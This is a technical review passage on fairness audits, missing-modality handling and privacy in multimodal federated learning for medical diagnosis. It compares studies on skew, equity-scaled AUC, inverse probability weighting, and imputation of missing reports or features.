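Under ordinary FedAvg, the video encoder was barely better than guessing, and the two modalities together did no better than sound alone. The video encoder's accuracy more than doubled when many clients had to train without sound, so the video was informative. On a second dataset, discarding a modality 20% of the time raised the combined accuracy from 62.2% to 63.4%, but discarding one 80% of the time lowered it to 58.5%.

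Fan and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Saha and colleagues. When half of the clients permanently had only sound or only video, FedAvg reached 55.7% on the emotion task, five points more than when every client had both. The gain persisted when the data were mildly skewed. But Fan and colleagues gave each modality its own encoder, let either modality be missing, and used much weaker skew than Saha and colleagues did. Any of these could explain the difference. Clients with one modality can evidently help a federation by training an encoder that other clients neglect.

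When one modality dominates training, it matters most for patients who lack that modality. A weak X-ray encoder makes little difference for a patient who also has a report, but a patient without a report depends entirely on the X-ray encoder. If one group has reports less often than another, dominance could widen the gap in sensitivity between them, though this cannot be tested with Fan and colleagues' data. According to *Boosting Multimodal Federated Learning via Chained Modality Optimization* (2026), most methods for clients with different modalities still train all of a client's modalities together and do not address the competition between them. Later methods try to balance the training signal across both modalities and patient groups.

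### Skew, federation and missing modalities compared

Debnath and colleagues compared how much skew reduces performance with how much federation itself does. They combined 3,000 public chest X-rays with synthetic clinical notes and trained a model to distinguish five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Every hospital had both modalities. At moderate skew, federated training kept 94% of the performance of training on pooled data.

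They then varied the number of hospitals from 3 to 20 and the Dirichlet parameter from 5 (mild skew) to 0.1 (severe skew). F1 was between 0.849 and 0.916 under mild skew and between 0.643 and 0.738 under severe skew. Severe skew lowered F1 by up to 0.27, while changing the number of hospitals changed it by at most 0.10. Severe skew was therefore much more damaging than federation, even with no modality missing. Saha and colleagues found a much smaller drop from skew when all the hospitals had reports, but they had far more data and trained for 100 rounds instead of 8.

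The comparison between levels of skew is more reliable than the individual scores. Debnath and colleagues matched each note to an X-ray by diagnosis, not by patient, and took different conditions from different image collections, so a model could classify images partly by recognising the collection instead of the disease. They ran each setting only twice. Under severe skew, three sets of runs with nominally the same setup averaged 0.643, 0.662 and 0.683.

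They also tested a federation with three hospitals that had both modalities and two that had only X-rays. With the notes withheld, replacing the missing text features with zeros gave an F1 of 0.688, and three methods that estimated those features gave between 0.693 and 0.706. These differences are too small to rank the methods. They also do not support the large benefit that Saha and colleagues found from imputation, although the two studies imputed different things and used different data.

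*MedMix* (Orzikulova, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the hospitals' modalities differed. One task was to predict the stage of Alzheimer's disease from up to four modalities, and the other was to predict death within a year from laboratory values, clinical notes and diagnosis codes. As the hospitals' modalities diverged, a standard transformer's F1 fell from 0.509 to 0.481 on the Alzheimer's task and from 0.616 to 0.565 on the mortality task. When each hospital had a unique set of modalities, F1 fell further, to 0.346 and 0.485. Some of the loss may come from patients having less data, and the study did not compare these results with training only on the modalities all the hospitals shared.

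Orzikulova and colleagues also compared mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs to different subnetworks, just before and just after the server averaged them. Averaging consistently improved the models when the hospitals had similar modalities, but sometimes made almost no difference or lowered F1 when the modalities differed.

The effects can also differ between clients. *BLOSSOM* (2026) reports that, in experiments on ECG data, the choice of averaging method mattered most for clients with a single modality, while those with several were fairly stable. A poor choice could therefore create a client gap that disadvantages the hospitals with the fewest types of data.

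## How to measure performance by patient group, hospital and available data

Hospitals can find a client gap by comparing their scores, but those scores may hide a gap between patient groups. Suppose that 80% of the patients at each of two hospitals belong to group A and 20% to group B. The model is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B. Each hospital then measures the same accuracy:

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.86$$

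The client gap is zero and the group gap is 20 points. Either hospital could find the group gap by scoring the two groups separately, but adding more hospitals with the same mix of patients would not reveal it.

Even comparing hospitals and then comparing groups can miss a problem. In this example, each hospital has equal numbers from each group:

| Accuracy | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
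| Hospital 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Both hospitals | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The totals are all 0.80, yet half the patients get a model that is right only 70% of the time. Only the individual cells show this. Totals can also hide differences between modality patterns, so an audit has to measure performance for each combination of group, hospital and available data.

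### Worst-group and worst-client scores

A worst-group score is the model's performance on the patient group where it does worst, and a worst-client score is its performance at the hospital where it does worst. In the first example, the worst-group accuracy is 0.70 and the worst-client accuracy is 0.86.

Unlike a gap, a worst-group score can't be improved by making the model worse for the better-served group. But a model with 70% accuracy in every group has the same worst-group accuracy as the model in the example, so reports should also give the overall score.

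### Calibration by group

A model is calibrated if its risk estimates are right on average, so that 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the disease. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) gives the fairness version, in which this must hold at every score $r$ and in every group $g$:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=g) = r$$

A model can be calibrated overall without meeting this condition. Suppose equal numbers of patients from two groups get a 30% estimate, and 40% of those in the first group and 20% of those in the second turn out to be sick. The estimate is right on average, but doctors who relied on it would undertreat the first group. Hospitals can run the same check by modality pattern, for example on patients without an ECG.

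Calibration by group usually conflicts with equalized odds when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose the model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups, so the equalized odds gap is zero. In a group of 1,000 with 200 sick patients, it flags 160 sick and 80 healthy people, and 67% of the flags are correct. In a group of 1,000 with 100 sick patients, it flags 80 sick and 90 healthy people, so 47% of the flags are correct and a flag indicates a lower risk of disease than in the first group.

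*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this conflict in practice. The study trained 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, varying the task, the patient attribute, the training method and its settings. One task was to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding, where a false positive means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong. Models with smaller gaps in false positive rate between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for combinations of sex and race.

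Whether error rates or calibration matter more depends on how doctors use the model. If the model only raises an alert, which patients benefit depends on the error rates at the alert threshold. If doctors see the estimated risk and weigh it themselves, calibration matters at least as much as those error rates.

### Equity-scaled AUC

Some papers combine accuracy and fairness in one number, the equity-scaled AUC. (AUC here is the same as AUROC.) The version in *FairEnc* (2026), a study of glaucoma detection, divides the overall AUC by one plus the sum of each group's distance from it:

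$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}}{1 + \sum_g \left|\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_g\right|}$$

Li and colleagues report one FedAvg result on eye images with an overall AUC of 74.6% and AUCs of 81.5% for Asian, 78.6% for Black and 71.9% for White patients. The deviations are 6.9, 4.0 and 2.7 points. The formula needs them as fractions:

$$\frac{0.746}{1 + 0.069 + 0.040 + 0.027} = \frac{0.746}{1.136} = 0.657$$

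The score is therefore 65.7%, lower than the AUC of any of the three groups. Most of the penalty comes from the Asian and Black patients, for whom the model does better than average. If a developer degraded the model until its AUC was 71.9% overall and for each group, two groups would lose and no patient would gain, but the equity-scaled AUC would rise from 65.7% to 71.9%. The worst-group AUC would stay at 71.9%.

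The overall AUC also compares sick patients in one group with healthy patients in another, so it isn't an average of the group AUCs. Suppose that in group A every healthy patient scores 0.6 and every sick patient 0.8, while in group B the scores are 0.1 and 0.3. The ranking is perfect within each group, so both have an AUC of 1. But every sick patient in group B scores below every healthy patient in group A. If the groups are the same size and have the same prevalence, the overall AUC is 0.75 and the equity-scaled AUC is 0.50. The low score reflects a real problem, since any shared threshold would treat the groups very differently, but a reader who saw only the 0.50 would probably assume that the group AUCs differ.

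Papers also use the same name for different formulas. *Fair Distillation* (2024) averages the deviations instead of adding them, and *FairMedFM* (2024) uses the standard deviation of the group AUCs. With the figures above, these versions give about 71.4% and 71.7% instead of 65.7%. A sum tends to grow with the number of groups, so a model would score lower across six ethnic groups than across two sexes even if every group deviated by the same amount.

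Li and colleagues prefer the equity-scaled AUC when there are more than two groups, because the equal opportunity and parity differences were designed for two. But difference measures are easy to extend to more groups. *FairEnc* computes the equalized odds gap from the highest and lowest group rates, and the result is still in percentage points that a doctor can interpret.

### An audit with 42 cells per hospital

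Suppose a model can use X-rays, ECGs and laboratory values. Each patient has at least one of these, which gives $2^3 - 1 = 7$ possible modality patterns. With three race groups and two sexes, an audit has $7 \times 3 \times 2 = 42$ cells per hospital, or 168 for four hospitals. A hospital that holds only X-rays has one possible pattern, so it can fill only six of its 42 cells, and a larger test set wouldn't fill the rest.

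The cells get small very quickly. A test set of 2,000 patients with 10% prevalence has 200 sick patients, fewer than five per cell on average, and the common patterns will take most of them. Sensitivity depends only on the sick patients. This is how uncertain an observed sensitivity of 80% is, using the Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well in small samples:

| Sick patients in the cell | Flagged | 95% confidence interval |
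|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |

The estimated difference in sensitivity between two patient groups is less certain than the estimate for either group. To measure that difference to within 5 percentage points when sensitivity is around 80%, a hospital needs about 490 patients with the disease in each group.

Small cells also make worst-group scores misleading. If a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in all 42 cells and each cell contains 25 sick patients, the lowest observed sensitivity will typically be about 60% by chance. About two of the 42 confidence intervals will also exclude the true value. An auditor should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance, such as Black and White patients without an ECG, and check any alarming result elsewhere in the table on new patients.

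Several images from one patient can make the sample look larger than it is. The test set in *Fair Evaluation of Federated Learning Algorithms for Automated Breast Density Classification* (Schmidt, Bearce and colleagues, 2024) had 23,954 images from 4,904 women, nearly five each. The model's errors on one woman's images are likely to be related, so a confidence interval that treats the images as independent will be too narrow. The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole patients, which means drawing patients at random with replacement, recomputing the score, and repeating this many times to see how much the score varies.

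#### Pooling small cells

The simplest way to get larger cells is to merge them. An auditor can combine hospitals, but this hides performance gaps between them. An auditor can also reduce the seven patterns of available data to two, such as "has an ECG" and "has no ECG", which is reasonable if the model depends mainly on one modality.

Partial pooling keeps the cells but moves each estimate towards a broader average, by more when the cell is small. If the model flags $x$ of $n$ sick patients in a cell and the broader average is $s_0$, one version is

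$$\hat{s} = \frac{x + k\,s_0}{n + k}$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the average counts. Take $s_0 = 0.80$ and $k = 20$. If the model flags 2 of 5 sick patients, the estimate rises from 40% to 72%. If it flags 40 of 100, the estimate rises only to 47%, because 100 patients are much better evidence.

Pooling will make a small group for which the model fails look nearly average. The choice of $s_0$ also matters. Moving the estimate for Black patients without an ECG towards the average for all patients without an ECG assumes that race makes little difference, which is what the audit is meant to test. Publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates lets readers see how much of each estimate comes from the cell's own data.

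### Why testing only on complete records misleads

Many studies avoid dealing with different patterns of missing data by using complete-case evaluation, which tests the classifier only on patients who have every modality. This hides any performance gap between groups that arises because some groups receive fewer medical tests. It can also misestimate overall performance, because patients with complete records differ from the rest.

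Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, correct for that difference with inverse probability weighting. They first train a model to estimate each patient's probability of having a complete record from the observed data $C$. Each complete record then gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\Pr(O_i = 1 \mid C_i)}$$

where $O_i = 1$ means that the record is complete. A patient of a kind that has a complete record only one time in five counts five times, once for herself and four times for similar patients whose data are missing.

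Suppose there are 1,000 sick patients with typical symptoms and 1,000 with unusual ones. Among the typical patients, 800 have every test, and the model detects 90% of them. Among the unusual ones, 200 have every test, and it detects 60%. Complete-case evaluation gives

$$\frac{800 \times 0.90 + 200 \times 0.60}{1{,}000} = 0.84$$

The weights are 1.25 and 5, so each kind of patient counts as 1,000 people and the corrected sensitivity is 0.75. The corrected estimate is less precise because 200 patients now carry half the total weight. The 1,000 complete records give only about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones.

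Choi and colleagues apply the weights in both training and testing. In their simulations, correcting both gave the estimates closest to the performance of a model trained and tested on complete data.

#### What the correction did in experiments

They began with a toy problem. Two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is a logical combination of them. For 10,000 simulated cases, they deleted $X_2$ and the outcome in 20% of cases when $X_1$ was 0 and in 80% when it was 1. These are the AUROCs of models that use only one of the inputs:

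| Outcome | Input | All data | Complete cases | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both are 1) | $X_1$ | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| AND (both are 1) | $X_2$ | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| OR (at least one is 1) | $X_1$ | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| OR (at least one is 1) | $X_2$ | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| XOR (exactly one is 1) | $X_1$ | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| XOR (exactly one is 1) | $X_2$ | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

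In the XOR example, the outcome is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so neither input alone predicts it and both should have an AUROC of about 0.5. But $X_1$ is 0 in 80% of the complete cases, and the outcome equals $X_2$ whenever $X_1$ is 0, so $X_2$ alone looks predictive in the complete cases. A hospital could similarly overestimate how well an expensive scan predicts an outcome on its own if doctors order it only after a particular result on a cheaper test.

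The correction helped less on two non-medical datasets, one of humour in recorded talks and one of hateful memes, after Choi and colleagues removed 70% of the data. With all the data, the models that combined both modalities had AUROCs of 0.69 for humour and 0.72 for memes. Complete-case evaluation gave 0.63 and 0.71, and the corrected method gave 0.62 and 0.71. The correction can't replace the removed training data because it only reweights the records that remain.

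The test on medical data used records from 98,397 adults at a New York hospital who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within a year of each other. The task was to use ECGs and chest X-rays to detect structural heart disease, which echocardiograms diagnose. Only 12,587 patients (12.8%) had an X-ray. After correction, the AUROC was 0.82 with the ECG alone, 0.73 with the X-ray alone and 0.83 with both, so adding the X-ray to the ECG helped very little.

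Choi and colleagues also split the information that the two tests carry about the disease into what each provides alone and what they share. The X-ray's own contribution was 0.01 both before and after correction, but it fell from about 5% to 1.8% of the total because the estimate of the shared information rose from 0.10 to 0.48.

#### Where the weights fail in a federation

The method requires that data be missing at random and that every kind of patient have some chance of a complete record. Client-level missingness violates the second condition. If a hospital has no ECG machine, its patients have zero probability of having an ECG, so the weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined. An analyst can leave hospital identity out of $C$ and use similar patients at other hospitals to represent these patients, but must then assume that the hospital a patient attends makes no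 difference once the other variables are known.

The corrected score estimates how well the model would do if every patient had every test, which is useful for deciding whether to buy ECG machines. To measure the performance patients get today, when some have no ECG, an audit has to run the model on every patient with whatever data that patient has. The gap between groups can be large under current testing and small under complete testing, or the reverse, so both results are worth reporting.

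Choi and colleagues note that some demographic groups have less complete records, partly because of insurance, but leave studying the effect on those groups to later work. Their experiments used pooled data.

### Comparing ways to withhold data

To learn how a model copes with missing data, researchers either hide data that a patient has or study patients who never had them. The three usual designs measure different things:

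| Design | Who lacks a modality | What it measures well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | patients picked by chance | the model's loss when the same patient loses a modality | the reasons real patients go without tests |
| Client-level mask | everyone at chosen hospitals | the effect of hospitals with different equipment | differences in testing within a hospital |
| Natural mask | patients who really lack it | performance under current care | what the missing test would have shown |

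Suppose a model detects 85% of the sick patients who had an ECG, and 75% of them when a researcher hides their ECGs. It detects 60% of the sick patients who never had an ECG, because many of them have unusual symptoms. The loss is 10 points with the random mask and 25 with the natural mask. The 10-point loss measures how much the ECG helps detection in the kind of patient who now gets one. The 25-point loss also includes the difference between the two kinds of patient, and part of that difference would remain if everyone had an ECG.

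A client-level mask can produce a performance gap between patient groups only if the groups attend different hospitals. If a simulation assigns patients to hospitals at random, each hospital has about the same share of every group, so removing ECGs from one hospital harms all groups about equally. To test fairness, the researcher must give the simulated hospitals both different populations and different modalities. The result then depends heavily on which hospital loses the modality, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with each hospital losing it in turn.

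A fourth design combines the benefits of the others by taking patients with complete records and giving each one the mask of a real patient from the same group and hospital with the same diagnosis. Each group then loses tests about as often as it does in practice, and the full records remain available for comparison. Patients with complete records may still differ from those they stand in for, so this design would also need the weights that Choi and colleagues use.

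### Testing at a hospital that took no part in training

A new hospital may have different patients, different machines and combinations of data types that no training hospital had. If the federation has no outside hospital to test on, it can leave out one hospital at a time, train on the rest and test on the one left out. The hospitals should fix the alert threshold before testing, since nobody could tune it on a new hospital's outcomes before using the model there.

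Schmidt and colleagues ran such a test after a public challenge to build federated classifiers of breast density. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see on a mammogram. Seven finalists' models sorted images into four density categories. The organisers ranked them on several measures, including AUC and kappa, which measures agreement with radiologists beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then tested the models on 8,603 images from a hospital that had not taken part.

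| Model | Kappa, challenge test | Kappa, new hospital | AUC, challenge test | AUC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, 1st place | 0.653 | 0.413 | 0.930 | 0.917 |
| Federated, 2nd place | 0.643 | 0.357 | 0.927 | 0.860 |
| Federated, 6th place | 0.608 | 0.116 | 0.922 | 0.779 |
| Trained on pooled data | not tested | 0.468 | not tested | 0.924 |

The winning model's kappa fell by more than a third, while its AUC barely changed. The model still separated denser breasts from less dense ones, so the boundaries between categories had probably shifted, perhaps because of the new machine. A federation that measured only AUC would have missed this. The model trained on pooled data also had a low kappa at the new hospital, so federated training wasn't the main cause of the drop.

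Fairness transfers less reliably than accuracy. When Yang and colleagues tested their classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals, models that were more accurate on the original data were consistently more accurate on the new data too. Fairness gaps were less consistent across the 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute they compared. In five, models with smaller gaps on the original data tended to have larger gaps on the new data, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between the original and new gaps was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

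A hospital that adopts a model therefore can't rely on the gaps between patient groups that the model's developers measured. Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal features held less information about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new sites, which may help a hospital choose between models before it has local results. They trained on pooled X-rays, so their work doesn't show whether this holds for federated models or for models that lack a data type.

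### What existing evaluations cover

The broadest benchmark for multimodal federated learning in medicine is Med-MMFL, in which Chhetri and colleagues compared six training algorithms on five datasets. Each dataset has two to four modalities, and together they cover ten, including several kinds of MRI, pathology images, ECGs and X-rays. The tasks range from outlining brain tumours to answering questions about health records. For the tumour images, each of the five centres that contributed data was a client. All the other splits were artificial, some even and some skewed.

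No algorithm was best in every setting. FedProx was best in 7 of the 16 skewed settings and none of the 8 even ones, while FedAvg was best in 3 skewed and 3 even settings. Training on pooled data was usually no more than 1.5 points better than the best federated result, but for chest X-rays with radiology reports it had an AUC of 92.4%, compared with 84.8% for the best federated model.

Chhetri and colleagues scored each shared model on one central test set. They don't report differences between hospitals or patient groups, and their main experiments don't remove data types from any client. The benchmark is good evidence about which algorithm to try first when every hospital has the same types of data, but it can't show which hospitals or patient groups do worse when the data types differ.

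#### Race and site in the breast density challenge

Schmidt and colleagues did break their results down by race, age and hospital. Their data came from 33 institutions, which they grouped into three simulated sites by type of mammography machine. The test patients were distributed like this:

| Patients | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,122 | 563 | 2,237 | 3,922 |
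| Black | 176 | 109 | 389 | 674 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 41 | 62 | 72 | 175 |
| Asian | 33 | 13 | 37 | 83 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All seven models did worst at Site 2, which had 9% of the training images. The average kappa was 0.47 there, 0.63 at Site 1 and 0.66 at Site 3. Most models did about equally well across races and ages, but some scored markedly lower for Latino patients. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to the small number of Latino patients in the training data.

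The table suggests another explanation, that at least part of the apparent race gap may come from differences between hospitals. Site 2 had 35% of the Latino patients but only 14% of the White ones. Even if the models had done equally well for every race within each site, this difference would have put Latino patients about 0.04 behind White patients on kappa (a rough figure, because kappas don't average exactly). Schmidt and colleagues also report that scores for White, Black and Latino patients were stable at Sites 1 and 3. An audit therefore needs to measure performance for each race at each hospital.

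Two American Indian patients are too few to support any conclusion about that group, and Schmidt and colleagues don't draw one. They also analysed race only on the challenge data, not at the new hospital, where performance was much lower. All inputs were mammograms, so the challenge didn't involve missing modalities.

#### How often studies treat fairness at all

Of the 38 healthcare studies in the systematic review by Mir and colleagues, 32 addressed fairness. That count is generous, because a study qualified if it discussed equity in substance, even if it didn't measure a gap. Nineteen studies considered fairness between clients and 11 tried to balance several kinds of fairness, with some studies counted in more than one category. None of the review's fairness categories concerns missing modalities.

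The review covers work published from 2020 to 2024, so it misses most of the recent research on multimodal federations. It also gives the number of full texts assessed as 268 in one place and 302 in another. Only 268 is consistent with the 230 exclusions and 38 remaining studies.

This is what the main evaluations discussed here measured:

| Evaluation | Training | Patient groups compared | Missing modalities | Unseen hospital |
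|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhetri and colleagues | federated | none | no | no |
| Schmidt and colleagues | federated | race, age | no | yes |
| Li and colleagues | federated | race, sex and others | no | no |
| Yang and colleagues | pooled | race, sex, age | no | yes |
| Choi and colleagues | pooled | none | yes | no |

None of them measured performance gaps between patient groups when modalities were missing. The two closest studies, by Sampath and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, used pooled records. Sampath and colleagues compared races but hid modalities at random. Zhu and colleagues hid modalities at rates that varied with patients' age and severity of illness, but reported only AUROC for those groups.

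### Privacy limits on audits

Hospitals can run an audit without sharing records. For each cell, a hospital sends four counts: sick patients, sick patients flagged, healthy patients and healthy patients flagged. The server adds them up and computes sensitivity and false positive rates for the whole federation. AUROC is harder because computing it requires comparing patients at different hospitals, but the server can approximate it closely if each hospital sends the number of sick and healthy patients in each range of scores.

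Small counts can identify people. If a hospital reports one sick Asian woman with only an ECG, anyone who knows that such a woman was in the test set learns that she has the disease. Leaving out small counts doesn't always help. If the hospital publishes a total of 43 sick Asian patients and the visible counts add up to 42, the hidden count must be one.

Better protections exist, but each weakens the audit. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum over all hospitals, so it can find a performance gap between patient groups but not the hospital that causes it. Differential privacy adds random noise to the counts, which makes the audit least accurate for small groups, the ones that most need it. At one common setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients. That makes no practical difference to a cell in which the model flagged 400 of 500 sick patients, but it can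 turn 4 of 5 into 3 of 6.

The model itself can also leak information. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular patient's records were in the training data. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, a successful attack reveals that the patient has cancer. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk for individual patients in seven medical datasets. On average the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they succeeded almost every time.

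The most exposed patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. In one set of emergency records, Black patients appeared among the most vulnerable 1% of records 31% more often than in the data as a whole, and patients on Medicaid appeared 126% more often. Average privacy risk can therefore hide differences between groups, as average accuracy can. Federated learning does not protect against this attack, because the attack needs only the finished model's predictions. Training with differential privacy lowered the risk.

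The 2026 conference paper *The Hidden Risk* reports that multimodal federated models are more vulnerable to membership inference because modalities contribute unequally to the model, and that different modalities can expose different patients. Checking only the combined model could therefore understate the risk. Neither paper measured the risk for minority patients with unusual modality patterns in a federation. It would be sensible to check these patients first because both their population group and their combination of data types are rare, but a hospital may have too few of them to publish the result safely.

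## Estimating what a missing modality would have added

Completion means estimating a missing modality, or its effect on the prediction, from the patient's other data. For a patient without an ECG, a hospital could estimate the recording itself, the features an encoder would have extracted from it, or only how much it would have changed the patient's predicted risk.

As with generated reports, none of these estimates adds information about the patient. If $X_{\text{obs}}$ is the data that are present and $g$ is the rule that fills the gap, then

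$$\Pr(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}}, g(X_{\text{obs}})) = \Pr(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}})$$

Completion would therefore add nothing to a model that already made perfect use of the available data, but real models can still gain from what other hospitals learned and from having the same kind of input at every hospital.

Completion has four possible targets: the raw data, the features, class prototypes (the average features of patients with a given diagnosis) and the prediction itself. The choice determines what the hospitals and the server must exchange:

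| Target | Exchanged besides the classifier | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, generated | a generator's parameters, or summaries of image style | for most generators, patients with both modalities |
| Raw data, retrieved | nothing more, since each hospital downloads the public records | a public set of patients with both modalities |
| Features | a network that translates one modality's features into another's | hospitals with both modalities |
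| Class prototypes | one average feature vector per diagnosis and modality | diagnoses, but no patients with both modalities |
| Prediction | a correction network | patients with the modality and at least one other |

### Generating the raw data

Raw data are the hardest to estimate, because a scan or a report contains far more detail than a diagnosis requires. Saha and colleagues, for example, used a network to write missing reports from X-rays, and they had to train it on data from a hospital that had both.

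*Federated Pseudo Modality Generation for Incomplete Multi-Modal MRI Reconstruction* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) generates missing images without needing paired ones. It uses T1- and T2-weighted MRI, which show the same anatomy with different contrast. A Fourier transform splits each image into an amplitude spectrum, which mostly carries its style, and a phase spectrum, which mostly carries its structure. Each hospital groups its amplitude spectra into clusters and sends the server only the cluster centres, which cuts communication by 97.5%. A hospital with only T1 images then mixes a randomly chosen T2 centre into the amplitude of its own image and keeps the phase.

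The result looks like a T2 image, but everything specific to the patient comes from the T1 image, so a lesion visible only on T2 could not appear in the result. Yan and colleagues tested the method on reconstructing images from incomplete scans, not on diagnosis.

#### Gaps within a recording

A modality can also be partly missing, for example when a sensor comes loose. *Conditional Imputation for Within-Modality Missingness in Multi-Modal Federated Learning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CondI, a method that fills such gaps with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible data in many small steps.

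The true missing values are unknown, so each hospital hides some of the values it recorded and trains a model to restore them from the rest of the patient's data and a learned code for the pattern of missing data. The hospital then trains a classifier on the incomplete recordings, but gives it filled-in recordings at prediction time. The server averages the models and the codes, and no public data are needed.

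On PTB-XL, a collection of 21,799 ECGs, Zheng and colleagues treated each of the 12 leads as a modality. With the most severe gaps, CondI classified 77.2% of recordings correctly. PEPSY, a method that marks gaps instead of filling them, reached 74.1%, and FedAvg reached 68.0%. On sleep recordings, PEPSY did better than CondI when only 20% of recordings had gaps. When those gaps were mild, PEPSY reached 54.2% and CondI reached 50.1%.

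The imputation seems to contribute little to these results. In a shorter training run on PTB-XL, removing both the imputation and the learned code lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 71.7% with severe gaps. That is about six recordings in the 628-recording test set that Zheng and colleagues describe. With the mildest gaps, the difference was one recording. Because these differences are small and come from a single random seed, CondI's lead over the other methods probably comes mostly from the rest of its design.

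### Borrowing reports from public patients

Instead of generating a report, a hospital can borrow a real one. Poudel, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *CAR-MFL*, do this with a public set of 2,701 X-ray and report pairs from 1,000 patients. For each X-ray without a report, a hospital does the following:

1. It runs the X-ray through the shared image encoder and finds the ten public X-rays with the most similar features.
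2. From those ten, it picks the one whose diagnoses best match the patient's. The match is the number of diagnoses they share divided by the number that either has.
3. It attaches that public patient's report to its own X-ray and trains on the pair.

The pairings never leave the hospital, which redoes them every round as the encoder improves. Over 30 rounds, an X-ray was paired with 16 different reports on average.

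A borrowed report may fit the patient badly, so the server gives hospitals without reports less influence over the text encoder. This precaution made little difference to validation AUROC, which varied by less than one point out of 100 across six settings, from no reduction to the strongest.

Step 2 uses the patient's diagnosis, so the full procedure works only during training. A new patient has no diagnosis to match.

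In the main experiment, ten simulated hospitals each had 810 patients from MIMIC-CXR, and only two had reports. Replacing the missing reports with zeros gave an AUROC of 79.7 (out of 100). Adding the public set as an extra client raised it to 82.0, and borrowing reports raised it to 87.3. If every hospital had had reports, the AUROC would have been 90.2.

A model trained on the public set alone reached 83.1. Adding ten hospitals' records with zeros in the gaps made the score slightly worse, while filling the gaps with borrowed reports raised it 4.2 points above the public-only model.

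### Estimating features

A later method from some of the same researchers needs no public data. Poudel, Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Federated Learning With Missing Modalities through Feature Imputation Network*, estimate only what the text encoder would have produced. The encoders reduce an X-ray and a report to 256 numbers each, $h_X$ and $h_R$. Hospitals with both modalities train a small network $\Phi$ to predict one from the other by minimising

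$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert \Phi(h_X^{i}) - h_R^{i} \right\rVert^2$$

The server averages these networks and sends the averaged network to every hospital. Hospitals without reports use it to estimate what the missing reports would have added, but don't train it. The network has 6.3 million parameters, about a tenth as many as R2Gen, the report generator used for comparison.

#### Class prototypes

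*Multimodal Federated Learning with Missing Modality via Prototype Mask and Contrast* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents PmcmFL, a method that substitutes class prototypes for missing modalities. Hospitals send their prototypes to the server, which averages them. If a patient with pneumonia has no report, the hospital substitutes the average features of pneumonia reports.

During training, the true diagnosis selects the prototype, so the filled-in features encode that diagnosis. For a new patient, the diagnosis is unknown, so the simplest version of the method finds the image prototype closest to the patient's X-ray and uses the text prototype for the same diagnosis. If a patient with pneumonia has an X-ray that looks normal, the model also receives the features of a typical normal report, which will tend to strengthen the mistake.

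Bao and colleagues reported that PmcmFL was more accurate than earlier methods on non-medical tasks, but it has done badly on medical data. On the Alzheimer's records that Orzikulova and colleagues used, PmcmFL had an F1 of 0.428 and FedAvg had 0.568 when hospitals had similar modalities. When the modalities differed greatly, PmcmFL had 0.203 and FedAvg had 0.516.

Prototypes can also guide training without an estimate of the missing data. In *Cross-Modal Prototype based Multimodal Federated Learning under Severely Missing Modality*, Le, Thwal and colleagues (2024) replace the missing data with zeros and pull each record's features towards a prototype that combines all modalities.

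#### Prototypes and experts together

*ProMoE-FL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a feature network. The server keeps each hospital's prototypes separate instead of averaging them. The network estimates a patient's text features from their X-ray features and the most relevant text prototypes, so two patients with the same diagnosis can get different estimates.

Several of these networks, called experts, run in parallel. A router weights their outputs according to the patient's features and whether the task is to estimate text from images or images from text. Every hospital sends its prototypes to the server, and hospitals with both modalities also send their experts.

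All of these methods share a test bed in which eight hospitals have only X-rays and two also have reports. In one version, every hospital's patients come from MIMIC-CXR. In the other, the X-ray-only hospitals use CheXpert and the other two use Open-I. The test patients always come from MIMIC-CXR. These are the AUROCs, averaged over three runs:

| What fills the gap | Hospitals from one source | Hospitals from different sources |
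|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 79.7 | 72.8 |
| Random numbers | 80.6 | 71.6 |
| Reports generated by R2Gen | 77.3 | 67.3 |
| Class prototypes (PmcmFL) | 77.0 | 67.5 |
| Feature imputation network | 86.2 | 77.2 |
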